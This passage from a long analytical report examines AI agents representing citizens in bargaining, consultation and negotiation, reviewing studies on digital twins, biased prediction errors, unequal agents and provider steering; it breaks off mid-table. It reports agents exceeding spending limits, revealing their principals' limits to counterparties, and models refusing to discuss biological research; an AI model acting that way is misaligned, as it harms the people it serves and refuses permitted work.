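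Suppose the warehouse firm has the right to make noise. The residents must pay it at least £9,000 to stop. If organising them costs £5 a head, they have only £7,000 of their £12,000 left to offer, and the noise continues. If agents bring the cost down to £1 a head, the residents can offer up to £11,000. They might settle at £10,000. The firm gains £1,000, and each resident pays £11 in all to avoid a £12 loss.

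If instead the residents have a right to quiet, the firm would have to pay them £12,000 for permission to earn £9,000, so it doesn't try. When bargaining is easy, the street ends up quiet either way, but the residents are £11,000 better off if they start with the right. Krier accepts that easy bargaining can't settle who should start with the right, and leaves this to the law and democratic politics.

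Agents may not get the cost of bargaining down to £1 by themselves. Imas and Krishnan gave language-model agents one good each and had them barter for another. The trades worked in very small groups, but with 8 to 12 agents fewer than half succeeded. When the researchers added an exchange with prices and money, every agent obtained the good it was seeking. Cheap bargaining seems to need a marketplace as well as capable bargainers. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) notes that researchers have barely explored contracts that such agents negotiate and carry out themselves.

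#### Free-riding

A resident who stays out of the deal gets the same quiet as her neighbours and pays nothing. At a cost of £1 a head, the coalition can afford the firm's price only if at least 819 residents join. If exactly 819 join, each has a reason to stay because the deal fails without her. But each pays about £11.99 to avoid a £12 loss, so an extra cost of two pence each would make staying out the better choice.

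Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argued that in a truly voluntary bargain, people first decide whether to take part and then negotiate. Their model has an efficient outcome, but even very small transaction costs upset it. Agents that lower these costs would therefore not be enough to secure that outcome. Paltseva and Ellingsen, in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, found that bargaining is efficient between two parties, but that with more than two, voluntary participation can leave a group with too little of something all its members want.

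When Hong and Lim (2016) had people play Dixit and Olson's game, the groups fell short of full efficiency but cooperated somewhat more than the theory predicts, especially when they were larger. An agent told to save its principal money might follow the theory more closely than its principal would.

Coase acknowledged that private bargaining breaks down when many parties are involved, as *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) points out. In that paper's model of firms replacing workers with machines, even free negotiation fails, because each firm still gains by automating, regardless of what the others do. The usual remedy for free-riding is to compel everyone to contribute. The council could charge every household £10 and pay the firm, but it would first need a vote to find out whether most residents want that.

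#### Concealed valuations

The residents' agents also have to find out how much each person values quiet, and anyone who expects to pay in proportion to that value has a reason to understate it. If 300 of the 1,000 residents claim that the noise costs them only £2 each, the apparent total loss falls to £9,000. After deducting £1 per resident for organising, the coalition offers £8,000 and the firm refuses, although a deal could have left everyone better off.

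Residents who are selling may be tempted to overstate the lowest price they would accept. Krier suggests that homeowners facing a developer could each enter that figure in private and let software turn the figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer at a common price. He argues that homeowners would then do best to be honest, because overstating a figure risks losing the deal without raising one's own payment. But if each homeowner must receive at least her minimum, the highest minimum sets the common price, and the person who entered it gains by raising it slightly, provided that the developer still accepts.

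Krier would also tax people on the price they claim, so that anyone who values her home at £10 million to block a development pays tax on £10 million. This would discourage bluffing but also penalise someone who really would hate to move. Better software can't remove the difficulty entirely. Satterthwaite and Roger Myerson proved in 1983 that, even with one buyer and one seller, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy if their valuations are private and it is uncertain who values the thing more.

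#### Wealth

The size of an offer depends on what people can afford as well as how much they care. If the noise disturbs the residents just as much but they can spare only £8 each, they can offer £7,000 after costs, and the lorries keep coming. Richer residents could offer enough to stop the same lorries. Krier gives the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a factory because he needs the cash.

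In response, he proposes two kinds of negotiation. Agents would bargain with money over commercial matters such as delivery routes, and with equal votes over matters such as the character of a neighbourhood. He would also have governments provide basic agents for people who can't afford one. That would equalise bargaining skill but not the money people have to bargain with. The warehouse's noise is both a commercial matter and part of the neighbourhood's character, so someone would have to decide which kind of negotiation applies.

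### A slate in place of a single winner

Voting and bargaining both end with one outcome, but sometimes a public body first wants to know what people think, and a single statement can leave out much of this. In the street example, the moderate rule would probably be the one in a consensus statement, though it is the first choice of 15 people in 100. A councillor who read only that statement wouldn't learn that the other 85 want something else.

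Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, propose a short list, or slate, of statements that represents the different opinions in proportion to how common they are. Their guarantee is called *balanced justified representation*. Suppose n people share a slate of k statements, and write uᵢ(α) for how well statement α captures person i's view. The process matches each statement to n/k people, rounded up or down. The slate passes if there is no group of at least n/k people, no alternative statement α and no threshold θ for which

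uᵢ(α) ≥ θ for everyone in the group, while all of them rate their own matched statements below θ.

With 100 people and five statements, any 20 people who agree on a view have a claim to be heard. If all 20 would like a single statement at least to a certain level, the process must give at least one of them a statement they like that much.

The process for building the slate uses a language model to predict how a person would rate a statement she hasn't seen and to write new statements for a given group. To choose five statements for 100 people, the process looks for the statement and the 20 people for which the lowest of the 20 ratings is as high as possible. It adds that statement to the slate, sets those 20 people aside and repeats the search among the rest.

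If 20 people would all rate some statement at least 5, the process guarantees that at least one of them gets a statement she rates 5 or better. Until the process first sets aside one of the 20, they are all available, so it could choose their shared statement. If it chooses another statement at that step, the 20 people it chooses it for must also all rate it at least 5, and they include the member just set aside. The guarantee doesn't extend to the other 19.

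On the street, such a slate would have two statements for the strict rule, two against any rule, and one shared by the remaining 20 people, 15 of whom want the moderate rule. A later paper also titled *Generative Social Choice* (2025) explains why the matching has to be balanced. Under a weaker requirement, a slate could give equal space to one statement for a policy and one against it, even if far more people hold one view than the other.

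The proof assumes that the model predicts and writes perfectly. When Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4o, its predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. The model was also poor at finding groups of people who could agree, so the researchers used a conventional clustering program for that. Newer models should come closer to meeting the proof's assumption. A model can also read only a limited number of people's views at once. Fish and colleagues showed that random samples are enough if opinions follow some pattern, as they almost certainly do, and that the samples don't need to grow with the population.

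The researchers then tested the whole process on abortion policy. They collected the views of 100 US residents, produced five statements, and showed these to a new sample of 100. After the researchers matched the statements to equal-sized groups, 84 people rated their own statement as capturing their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". The result is impressive for such a divisive subject, but it comes from one topic and a survey in which nothing was at stake.

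A slate describes opinion, but the council still has to choose one delivery rule, which brings back all the difficulties of choosing. The guarantee also depends on counting each person once. If the agents of the 40 residents who want no rule each registered five times, the process would count 260 participants and allot one statement to every 52. Those 40 residents would get three of the five statements and most of a fourth.

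## Experiments on whether agents represent people faithfully

The agents in the street example were assumed to report their residents' wishes perfectly. Researchers have tested how close real systems come to this in two main ways. Some hide part of what a person has said, have a model predict it and count the mistakes. Others let people watch an agent speak for them and then ask them how well it did. Agents tend to look better when the people they represent judge them.

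### Predicting what people would choose

During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, a website called Brazucracia showed visitors pairs of proposals and asked which they preferred. The proposals came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva on the left and Jair Bolsonaro on the right. In 2024 Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo used the answers for an early test of language models as digital twins. Gudiño-Rosero's thesis on augmented democracy includes the study as a chapter.

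The data covered 267 people, 67 proposals and 8,719 choices. The researchers trained six models on the choices of half the people and tested them on the choices of the other half. The only information the models received about each person was details such as age, sex, education, location and political orientation. The best model, LLaMA-2, predicted 77% of the choices correctly, and the next three predicted about 70%.

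Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the researchers also compared the models with a harder standard, a "bundle rule" which assumes that left-wing people always pick Lula's proposals and conservatives always pick Bolsonaro's. The models did better than the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. For left-wing participants and Lula's proposals, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model was right at least 80% of the time. The models also correctly predicted 65% to 77% of the choices between two proposals from the same candidate, for which the rule makes no prediction.

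All six models predicted conservatives and centrists less well than left-wing participants, and people without a degree less well than graduates. These gaps remained after the researchers retrained the models on groups of equal size, so a shortage of conservatives among the participants can't be the whole explanation. Some models gave the same answer less than 70% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals.

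These twins represented types of people more than individuals. Two left-wing men of 26 with master's degrees in Rio de Janeiro would have had the same twin. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave their models far more to work with. Each twin had one American's answers to over 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and much else. The researchers then ran 19 new studies, on subjects from politics to luxury shopping, in which 1,784 of these people and their twins answered the same questions. They measured accuracy as

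accuracy = 1 − (average gap between the person's answer and the twin's) ÷ (length of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The researchers also calculated a correlation, which is 1 if the twins reproduce the differences between people perfectly and 0 if they miss them altogether.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
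|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Nearly nine-tenths of the twins' advantage over random answers came from the model alone, without any information about the person. On most questions, people's answers are fairly close to the typical one, so a model that always gives a typical answer is seldom far wrong. The 500 answers helped the model tell people apart only a little. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes that Peng and colleagues measured. The typical resident has no use for a bus at 4 a.m., so an agent like this would misrepresent the hospital porter on the subject she cares about.

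Higher figures for digital twins often measure accuracy relative to people's own consistency. Park and colleagues, who built twins from two-hour interviews with over 1,000 people, reported 85% in 2024. They divided the twins' accuracy by the accuracy with which people repeated their own answers later. This is reasonable, since a twin cannot be expected to match people's answers better than they do themselves, but it raises the figure. In an earlier test of the twins that Peng and colleagues used, it raised accuracy from 72% to 88%.

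Politicians leave much fuller records than voters do. In a later chapter, Gudiño-Rosero describes agents for 138 members of the Swiss parliament, built from speeches, votes and documents from 2003 to 2023. Each agent rated how well its party's press releases on later legislation expressed the lawmaker's view. A model then gave a second rating based on what the same lawmaker had said in parliament about that legislation. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.68 for the Social Democrats and 0.54 for the Greens, but only 0.22 for the right-wing Swiss People's Party. Possible reasons are that conservatives' views are more varied, that right-wing speeches more often describe a situation than demand a particular action, and that the models' training data has gaps. No lawmaker checked either rating, so the correlations measure how well the agents agree with the speeches, and only indirectly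 how well they agree with the politicians.

The Swiss agents also drafted joint statements for their parties. The agents rated these statements as covering more of a party's internal factions than its press release did in 10 of 12 cases for the Social Democrats and 7 of 11 for the People's Party. The comparison is biased towards the statements, because the agents that rated them had also helped revise them, and a party usually writes a press release to look united.

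### Writing on someone's behalf

An advocacy agent has to put a person's view into words as well as pick a side. Jarrett and colleagues tested this on the British discussion groups whose members criticised a draft consensus statement. Models that had not been fine-tuned were poor substitutes for a whole group, so the researchers fine-tuned two models, one 30 times the size of the other, on criticisms by 1,828 participants. They then tested the models on 462 other people discussing other questions.

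One participant in a discussion of a wealth tax accepted the tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The small trained model wrote on this person's behalf that the draft "captures the nuances of the issue well". This omits the warning, which was the only point the participant wanted to make. The larger trained model also wrote in support of the draft, but added that the tax shouldn't be so severe that people leave.

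When trained models wrote the criticisms, the group's estimated agreement with the final statement fell little or not at all, even when models replaced every participant. But another model made that estimate, and no participant read the criticism written in their name. Jarrett and colleagues accept that human endorsement is the strongest test of a representative. The task was also easier than the one the porter's agent would face, because each participant had already written an opinion on the question under discussion.

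### Errors that lean one way

Suppose 1,000 residents have agents, and 520 of the residents want to keep the night bus while 480 would cancel it. The agents report 850 people's views correctly. If the 150 mistakes are split evenly, with 75 in each direction, the transport authority still counts 520 for the bus and 480 against. If every mistake turns a supporter into an opponent, it counts 370 for and 630 against. The agents are 85% accurate in both cases. Having more people take part tends to cancel out mistakes in random directions, but not mistakes that lean one way.

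Real models make mistakes of this kind. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had two models predict how almost 11,000 American survey respondents said they had voted in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1, a small open model. They predicted about 85% of individual votes correctly, but misjudged the Democratic share of the vote by 10 percentage points or more in some demographic groups.

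Asking a model the same question repeatedly and taking the majority answer didn't reduce these errors, since a mistake the model makes every time will also be the majority answer. Telling it to be fair could double the error for a group. The instruction can encourage a model to treat groups alike, although they vote differently.

Withholding demographic information sometimes reduced Claude's errors for groups. When the researchers left gender out of the profiles, Claude's largest error for men or women fell by 42%, and leaving out education cut its largest error for an educational group by 64%. But leaving out race raised the average error for racial groups by over 40%. None of these omissions lowered individual accuracy, so a developer who tracked only that figure would have missed their effects on groups.

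The lean can also favour a party. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) compared a language model's advice to German voters with a formula that picks the party closest to each voter's views, based on experts' ratings of the parties. The two recommended the same party to just under 70% of voters. But the model recommended the far-right AfD to 29%, compared with 20% for the formula, and hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW. Only 15% of these voters said they had voted for the AfD, so its share would have nearly doubled if agents had cast their votes on the model's advice. People choose parties for many reasons that neither method included, so the formula isn't a perfect guide to what they want.

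### What 746 people thought of being represented

Anthis and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, use the term *pluralistic agents* for agents that deliberate on behalf of individuals so that decisions about AI take account of a wide range of views. In the first trials, the agents represented simulated people and wrote rules for "swarms" of AI agents that work together with little human direction. Each simulated person named the rule they most wanted. In 90% of cases they later found it in their own group's policy, but in 69% they also found it in a policy from a group where they had no agent. The agents agreed so readily that all 1,000 discussions ended as early as the software allowed.

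Since broad rules pleased almost everyone, the researchers switched to budgets, where more money for one priority means less for another. They then recruited people for a preregistered study, in which researchers record their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. The 746 participants roughly matched the US population in age, gender, race and party. Each divided a budget among four priorities on three different AI topics. On privacy, for example, the priorities were requiring consent, limiting government surveillance, using as little personal data as possible, and paying people for their data. The participants used a different process for each topic, in random order:

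- **Speaking directly.** The participant joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other people. A separate AI, the Policy Writer, revised the budget after each of three rounds.
- **Being represented.** An agent asked the participant for a preferred split and put two follow-up questions. It then spoke for the participant in a similar discussion.
- **Single AI.** The Policy Writer interviewed the participant, read four mock interviews with simulated people, and worked out a budget alone.

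At the end, participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for speaking directly, 6.9 for being represented and 6.1 for the single AI. They had also given quick ratings during each process and filled in questionnaires on satisfaction and fairness after it. The fairness questions covered, for instance, whether the process was free of bias and whether participants had influenced the result.

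The next table gives the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. The last column divides the agent's advantage over the single AI by the advantage of speaking directly.

| Measure | Speaking directly over single AI | Agent over single AI | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.38 | 0.26 | 68% |
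| Fairness questionnaire | 0.30 | 0.25 | 82% |
| Final comparison | 0.57 | 0.33 | 58% |
| Ratings during the process | 0.20 | 0.08 | 40% |

Anthis and colleagues highlight the 68% and 82% figures. Both are correct, but the other two measures give lower shares by the same calculation, so "about two-fifths to four-fifths" would be a better summary. The study found no significant difference in fairness between speaking and being represented. Any difference is probably small, at most about 0.12 standard deviations.

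Participants also divided the money themselves before and after each process. Their splits moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they spoke for themselves and 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. Nobody in the study gave a split twice with no discussion in between, so some of the movement may have come from people failing to repeat their earlier numbers.

#### Why people still preferred to speak

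Inaccuracy doesn't seem to explain why participants preferred to speak for themselves. They generally thought that their agent had represented them accurately and had said nothing they wouldn't have said, and adjusting for these opinions hardly changed the preference. Some of the written comments suggest a loss of control. One participant reported having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview", and another thought the agent had been "steamrolled". Others were glad to be represented because they had struggled to keep up with the AI agents when they spoke for themselves.

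The researchers made some agents more cooperative than others. Participants whose agents were less cooperative, and so pushed harder for their priorities, were more favourable to being represented. In the paper's separate experiment with 5,947 simulated deliberations, uncooperative agents also gained influence. This is awkward for anyone designing such a system, because both satisfaction and self-interest would encourage people to choose uncooperative agents.

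Participants were most excited about agents that could handle technical subjects. They worried most that people might manipulate the agents, and about 80% were at least moderately worried about this. Their next greatest worries were bias and a loss of diversity in the views heard.

#### What the study leaves open

All the other members of each discussion were simulated. A real neighbour might take offence at being answered by software, or refuse to talk to it. Participants split evenly when they compared being represented by an agent with a discussion among humans, but they had to imagine the human discussion.

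The budgets were also imaginary, and people may be more relaxed about an agent that divides imaginary money than about one that negotiates over their street. Participants followed the discussion and rated their agent as it spoke, so it saved them little time. The study also did not compare being represented by an agent with having no say, which is the porter's realistic alternative.

The participants mainly reported how they felt about the process. Their feelings matter because people are unlikely to accept decisions from a process they resent, but a satisfied participant may still have a poor representative. In their simulations, Anthis and colleagues measured how close the final budgets came to each person's wishes. Their results for the human participants cover ratings and changes of mind instead.

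### When people misjudge their own agents

Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, compared people's opinions of their agents with what the agents did. Twelve people in Britain helped build agents to represent them on home energy. In an interview, each participant corrected a written profile and tested the agent on three scenarios. The software revised the profile when the agent got an answer badly wrong. Fell then put five new scenarios to the participants and, separately, to their agents.

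Ten of the twelve participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. The answers to the new scenarios were much more mixed. The participants sometimes supported neither side, but the agents always took one and were more likely to express strong support or opposition. One scenario proposed charging electric cars more slowly when renewable power was scarce. Whenever a person and an agent took opposite sides on this, the agent was in favour and the person against. The people worried about needing the car in a hurry, while the agents wrote about the benefits to the grid.

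No participant could have noticed this pattern, because each saw only one agent. By the end of the interview, the agent was also giving good answers to the scenarios the participant had just corrected, which was little evidence of how it would handle a new subject.

Some participants shifted towards their agents' views. One had argued for a discounted tariff that would encourage poorer households to use power at off-peak times. The agent objected that such households might find this difficult, and the participant decided that it had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want". The agent may have helped this person think, as a good adviser would, or the participant may have preferred to sound considerate. Either way, the participant's approval doesn't show that the agent had captured their original view.

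Twelve people are too few to show how common such errors are, and most of them had no settled opinions on energy tariffs. But people also misjudged their agents in another experiment. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared an agent that followed people's written instructions with one that learned from their past choices. The agent that learned from choices did at least as well for about three-quarters of the participants. Those who chose the agent with written instructions believed, on average, that it was the better of the two, but it was the worse. This is a problem for advocacy agents that begin with an interview, which also relies on what people say about themselves.

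The porter could test her agent more strictly by answering twenty questions about local policy and giving it only ten of her answers. If it predicts the other ten badly, she knows to check its drafts. But only someone who can compare many agents with the people they represent, such as the provider or an outside auditor, could find out whether the agents of thousands of other night workers make the same mistake.

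## Experiments on unequal agents

An agent that states the porter's views perfectly can still lose the argument over the 4 a.m. bus. A developer who wants the money spent on a new station may have a better model, give it better instructions, or send a hundred agents when the porter has only one. Researchers have begun to measure how much these advantages matter, mostly by having agents divide a budget or haggle over a price.

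### What money buys

*Agentic Inequality* distinguishes between the availability, quality and quantity of agents. Availability is whether someone can use an agent at all, which depends on language and digital skills as well as price. Quality includes the model's intelligence, speed and reliability, the tools and databases it can access, and its disposition, such as how assertive it is. Quantity is the number of agents a person can run. How much people gain also depends on how well they direct their agents.

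Money most directly buys more agents, since each extra one adds a little to the running cost, though the benefit shrinks if the agents are so alike that they produce much the same work. Money also buys better agents, because providers charge more for stronger reasoning or faster responses. It matters less for basic access, since companies offer cheap agents to attract users. Skill in giving instructions is harder to buy than a better model, but a company can hire someone who has it.

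### Who moves a group's decision

Anthis and colleagues tested what gives one agent more influence than another in budget discussions among agents for five simulated people. The Policy Writer again wrote the budget. The researchers started 6,000 deliberations and dropped 53 because models refused to discuss biological research, leaving 5,947.

They varied six things at random: the length of an agent's messages (from about 5 to 100 words), how cooperative it was, whether it argued analytically or through simple emotional appeals, whether it asked for specific percentages, its place in the speaking order, and the model it ran on. They then compared the final budget with the one each simulated person had wanted beforehand. Suppose someone has these preferences for a privacy budget:

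| | Consent | Limits on surveillance | Using less data | Paying people for data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Final budget | 25% | 35% | 20% | 20% |
| Difference | 15 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

The differences add up to 30. Half of that, 15, is the percentage of the money that would have to move to give this person exactly what they wanted. Subtracting 15 from 100 gives a similarity of 85 points.

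Agents had more influence when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, asked for specific percentages or spoke later in the round. An analytic style made no significant difference. Among the models, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did not differ significantly from one another.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 6,000 deliberations in which every agent ran on one of Google's Gemini models. The same factors mattered, and the figures below, from this repeat, show how much. The figures for length and cooperation assume that each factor's effect is constant across its whole range.

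| Change | Gain in similarity (points) |
|---|---|
| Having an agent in the group at all | 6.2 |
| Writing 100 words per message instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Lowest cooperation score instead of highest | 3.1 |
| Asking for the person's preferred percentages | 2.5 |
| Speaking last instead of first | 1.8 |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of least | 1.3 |

Each setting has a modest effect, but together they could matter a good deal. On a budget of £1 million, writing at full length would direct about £34,000 more to where the person wants it. If the effects of the settings add up, an agent with the worst instructions on length, cooperation and percentages would gain its principal only about 1.5 points over having no agent in the group, while one with the best instructions would gain about 10. Those instructions cost almost nothing to give. The choice of model, which people may have to pay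 for, mattered less within the Gemini family, although the gap between models from different companies was wider.

Exaggerating did not help the agents. The researchers told some agents to demand far more than the person wanted, such as 100% for a priority that the person wanted at 60%. In the main experiment this worked less well than asking for the true figure, and in the Gemini repeat the two worked about equally well. This is encouraging because voting and bargaining rules often reward false reports. However, the exaggerating agents also had to wait for the first draft before making their demands, which may have reduced their influence.

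The people in this experiment were simulated, and one model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, wrote every budget. A different model, or a human official, might be less influenced by long messages. Longer messages would probably also help less if every agent wrote them, and all the agents would then be writing 100 words for little benefit. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting each agent's turns to speak, but have not tested this.

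### Strong agents against weak ones

In a price negotiation, one side's gain is the other's loss, so what a weaker agent costs its principal is easier to see. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had nine models haggle over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. The buyer's agent had a spending limit, and the seller's agent knew the estimated wholesale cost.

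To measure the cost of a weak agent, the researchers started with negotiations in which both sides used DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest bargainers. They then replaced one side's model with GPT-3.5 or one of two small Qwen models. Buyers with the weaker agents paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with them received 7% to 14% less.

These percentages refer to the price, so the seller's profit falls by a larger percentage. If a car costs the dealer $16,000 and would normally sell for $20,000, a price 14% lower cuts the profit from $4,000 to $1,200. The comparison covers only 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal, and the weak models were already old or small in 2025.

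Some agents also broke their instructions. The smaller Qwen model exceeded its buyer's limit in about 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Several models told the seller how much they could spend, and the seller then pushed the price up towards that figure. A resident's agent could similarly tell a developer the lowest compensation the resident would accept.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal agents with real people and belongings. The company, which makes the Claude models, recruited 69 employees and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded in the office's Slack channels without consulting them.

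The researchers ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Participants exchanged goods based on the deals from one of the all-Opus runs, and they learned which run it was only after rating the results.

People whose agent was Opus completed about two more deals than people whose agent was Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences were roughly 13% and 12% of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, the same buyer agreed to pay $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

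The people who got worse deals mostly didn't notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, participants rated deals 4.05 on average with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. Chance could easily produce that split, though a group this small could also hide a modest preference for Opus. Still, participants had an unusually good chance to spot the difference, since they saw their results from all four runs side by side.

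However, a more capable model doesn't always get the better deal. Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. A buyer who knew the likely demand for a product bargained with a seller who didn't. Within OpenAI's family, the stronger model took the larger share of the gains. But when each company's best model faced the others, Alibaba's Qwen, though highly capable, was the weakest seller, keeping only 27% of the gains.

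Capability mattered more for avoiding bad deals. The least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the most capable never did. For someone who can afford only a basic agent, a simple program that checks each deal against their limits may therefore help more than an upgrade.

### Skill in giving instructions

In Liang and Xu's experiment, the strongest influence on who gained was each agent's estimate of the losses from delay. The person who deploys an agent can set this estimate for free by telling the agent to bargain as if waiting would do little harm.

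In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra studied people's skill at instructing AI agents to negotiate. Participants wrote strategies for agents that would haggle over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could get a similar car for $22,000, so each pair of agents had $4,000 to divide. Participants earned a larger bonus if their agent won more of it, and they could test their instructions as often as they liked before submitting them.

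The agents' results varied at least as much as when people haggled for themselves. The text of the instructions explained about 63% of the variation, and the writers' personal characteristics explained about 17%. Better models made little difference. The researchers call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and warn that it may become a new source of inequality. Giving everyone an excellent model for free would not remove it.

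Instructions mattered much less in Project Deal than in the car experiment. Employees who told their agents to bargain aggressively were no more likely to sell their items and did not pay significantly less for what they bought. Their items sold for about $6 more, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set. Instructions may have mattered less because the employees only mentioned a bargaining style in a short interview, whereas participants in the car experiment wrote and tested entire strategies.

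It is also unclear whether an agent should be friendly. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) reports on a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o mini. Over about 120,000 negotiations, warm agents reached agreement more often but got less out of the deals they made. Dominant agents got more out of theirs.

This fits the budget experiment, where uncooperative agents gained influence. Those agents couldn't block a deal, because the Policy Writer produced a budget whatever they said. A public consultation is similar, since the transport authority will decide about the bus whether or not anyone agrees. Being stubborn may therefore help residents in a consultation but lose them a deal when they bargain with a warehouse over noise.

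### From haggling to public decisions

The finding most likely to carry over to politics is that people don't notice when their agent is weak. Someone buying a bike can at least look up what similar bikes cost, but a citizen whose bus route is cancelled has no way to tell whether a better agent would have saved it.

The effects of message length and specific demands might carry over where an authority uses a language model to summarise comments, because that model would do much the same job as the Policy Writer. But an official who reads the comments personally may skim the long ones. The advantage of speaking last probably wouldn't carry over, since officials usually weigh the comments together after the deadline.

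The losses in dollars are less informative, because a seller gains from every dollar a weak buyer gives up, while an official reading a planning objection is not trying to extract anything from the objector. If the porter's agent finds that the passenger counts stop at midnight, it has made its point, and that fact would be equally true if a much more capable model had found it. A better model helps when the flaw is hard to find or when the two sides have to bargain. In a market, a buyer with a weak agent has the safeguard of being able to refuse the deal and go elsewhere, but a resident has to live with the council's decision.

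These experiments also gave each person on either side of a negotiation or discussion only one agent, so they don't show what someone would gain by sending a hundred. Unequal numbers of agents may be the most important inequality in politics, where a large volume of messages can sway a legislator or overwhelm a consultation.

### Will cheap agents close the gap with lobbyists?

Political influence is already very unequal. Bloomberg Government put spending on federal lobbying in the United States at about $5.3 billion in 2025. Exact totals are hard to calculate because clients and lobbying firms both report some of the same payments, as the Washington Examiner's *The New Golden Age of lobbying* explains. Hardly any of this money pays for someone to represent workers such as night-shift porters.

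The first argument that agents will narrow the gap is that they are getting cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, and that for other tasks the fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5-fold to 10-fold a year for a given level of performance. Even at the slowest of these rates, work that costs £5 today would cost 20p in two years. Roytburg (2026) reported in September, in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, that tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, were still getting cheaper.

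People may not need a subscription to get a good agent. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the leading models. The budget experiment is also encouraging. Having an agent in the group was worth nearly five times as much as moving from the least to the most influential Gemini model, so people who now have nobody to speak for them have the most to gain.

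But falling prices help everyone. If a pound buys ten times as much work next year, a company that spends £10,000 will still get a thousand times as much as a resident who spends £10. A model that is a year behind can write a sound objection, but may do badly when bargaining against this year's best. Lobbyists also sell access, which doesn't get cheaper when text does. In a field experiment published in 2016, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had a campaign group request meetings with members of Congress. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend if their office learned the visitors were political donors. OpenAI, which could presumably have as many agents as it wants, still increased its federal lobbying spending by nearly 70% in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*.

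Many people also don't use AI yet. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put adoption of generative AI at nearly 53%. Generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did, but many of the people counted may only have asked a chatbot a few questions. In a Pew Research Center survey from early 2025, about half of American college graduates had used ChatGPT, compared with about a fifth of people who had not gone beyond high school. College graduates already take part in politics more, so at first agents could well add to the influence of people who already have plenty of it.

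Both predictions may be right, for different kinds of decision. Cheap agents should narrow the gap where officials must answer a good argument whoever makes it, as in notice and comment or a planning decision. They are more likely to widen it where the result depends on volume, bargaining strength or personal access. This judgement rests on indirect evidence, because none of the experiments compared citizens' agents with professional lobbyists on a real policy.

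*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies for unequal agents: a basic service for everyone, and credentials that would let an agent deal only with others of similar ability. Matching agents this way could work in a market with many buyers and sellers, but it wouldn't help residents negotiating with a developer, because they can't choose a different developer with a weaker agent. A council could instead offer both sides the same agent for the negotiation, though the developer could still prepare with a better one. For consultations, the council could limit how many comments each person submits, but this would require identity checks, which can burden poorer people.

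## What studies show about steering by the agent's provider

The porter's agent takes instructions from its provider as well as from her. The provider chooses the model and writes the standing instructions that the agent receives before hers, and it can change either overnight. If the provider's interests differ from hers, the agent has to serve both, and she usually doesn't see the provider's instructions.

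A provider's influence can take three forms. *Deliberate steering* is a company's attempt to shift its users' politics, for example by telling its agents to play down objections to a law the company supports. *Unintended bias* is a leaning that training produced without anyone choosing it. *Uniformity* means that many agents running on one model send officials messages with much the same arguments and tone, which narrows the debate even if the arguments favour neither side.

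### Where the influence could enter

| Route | What could happen to the porter | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
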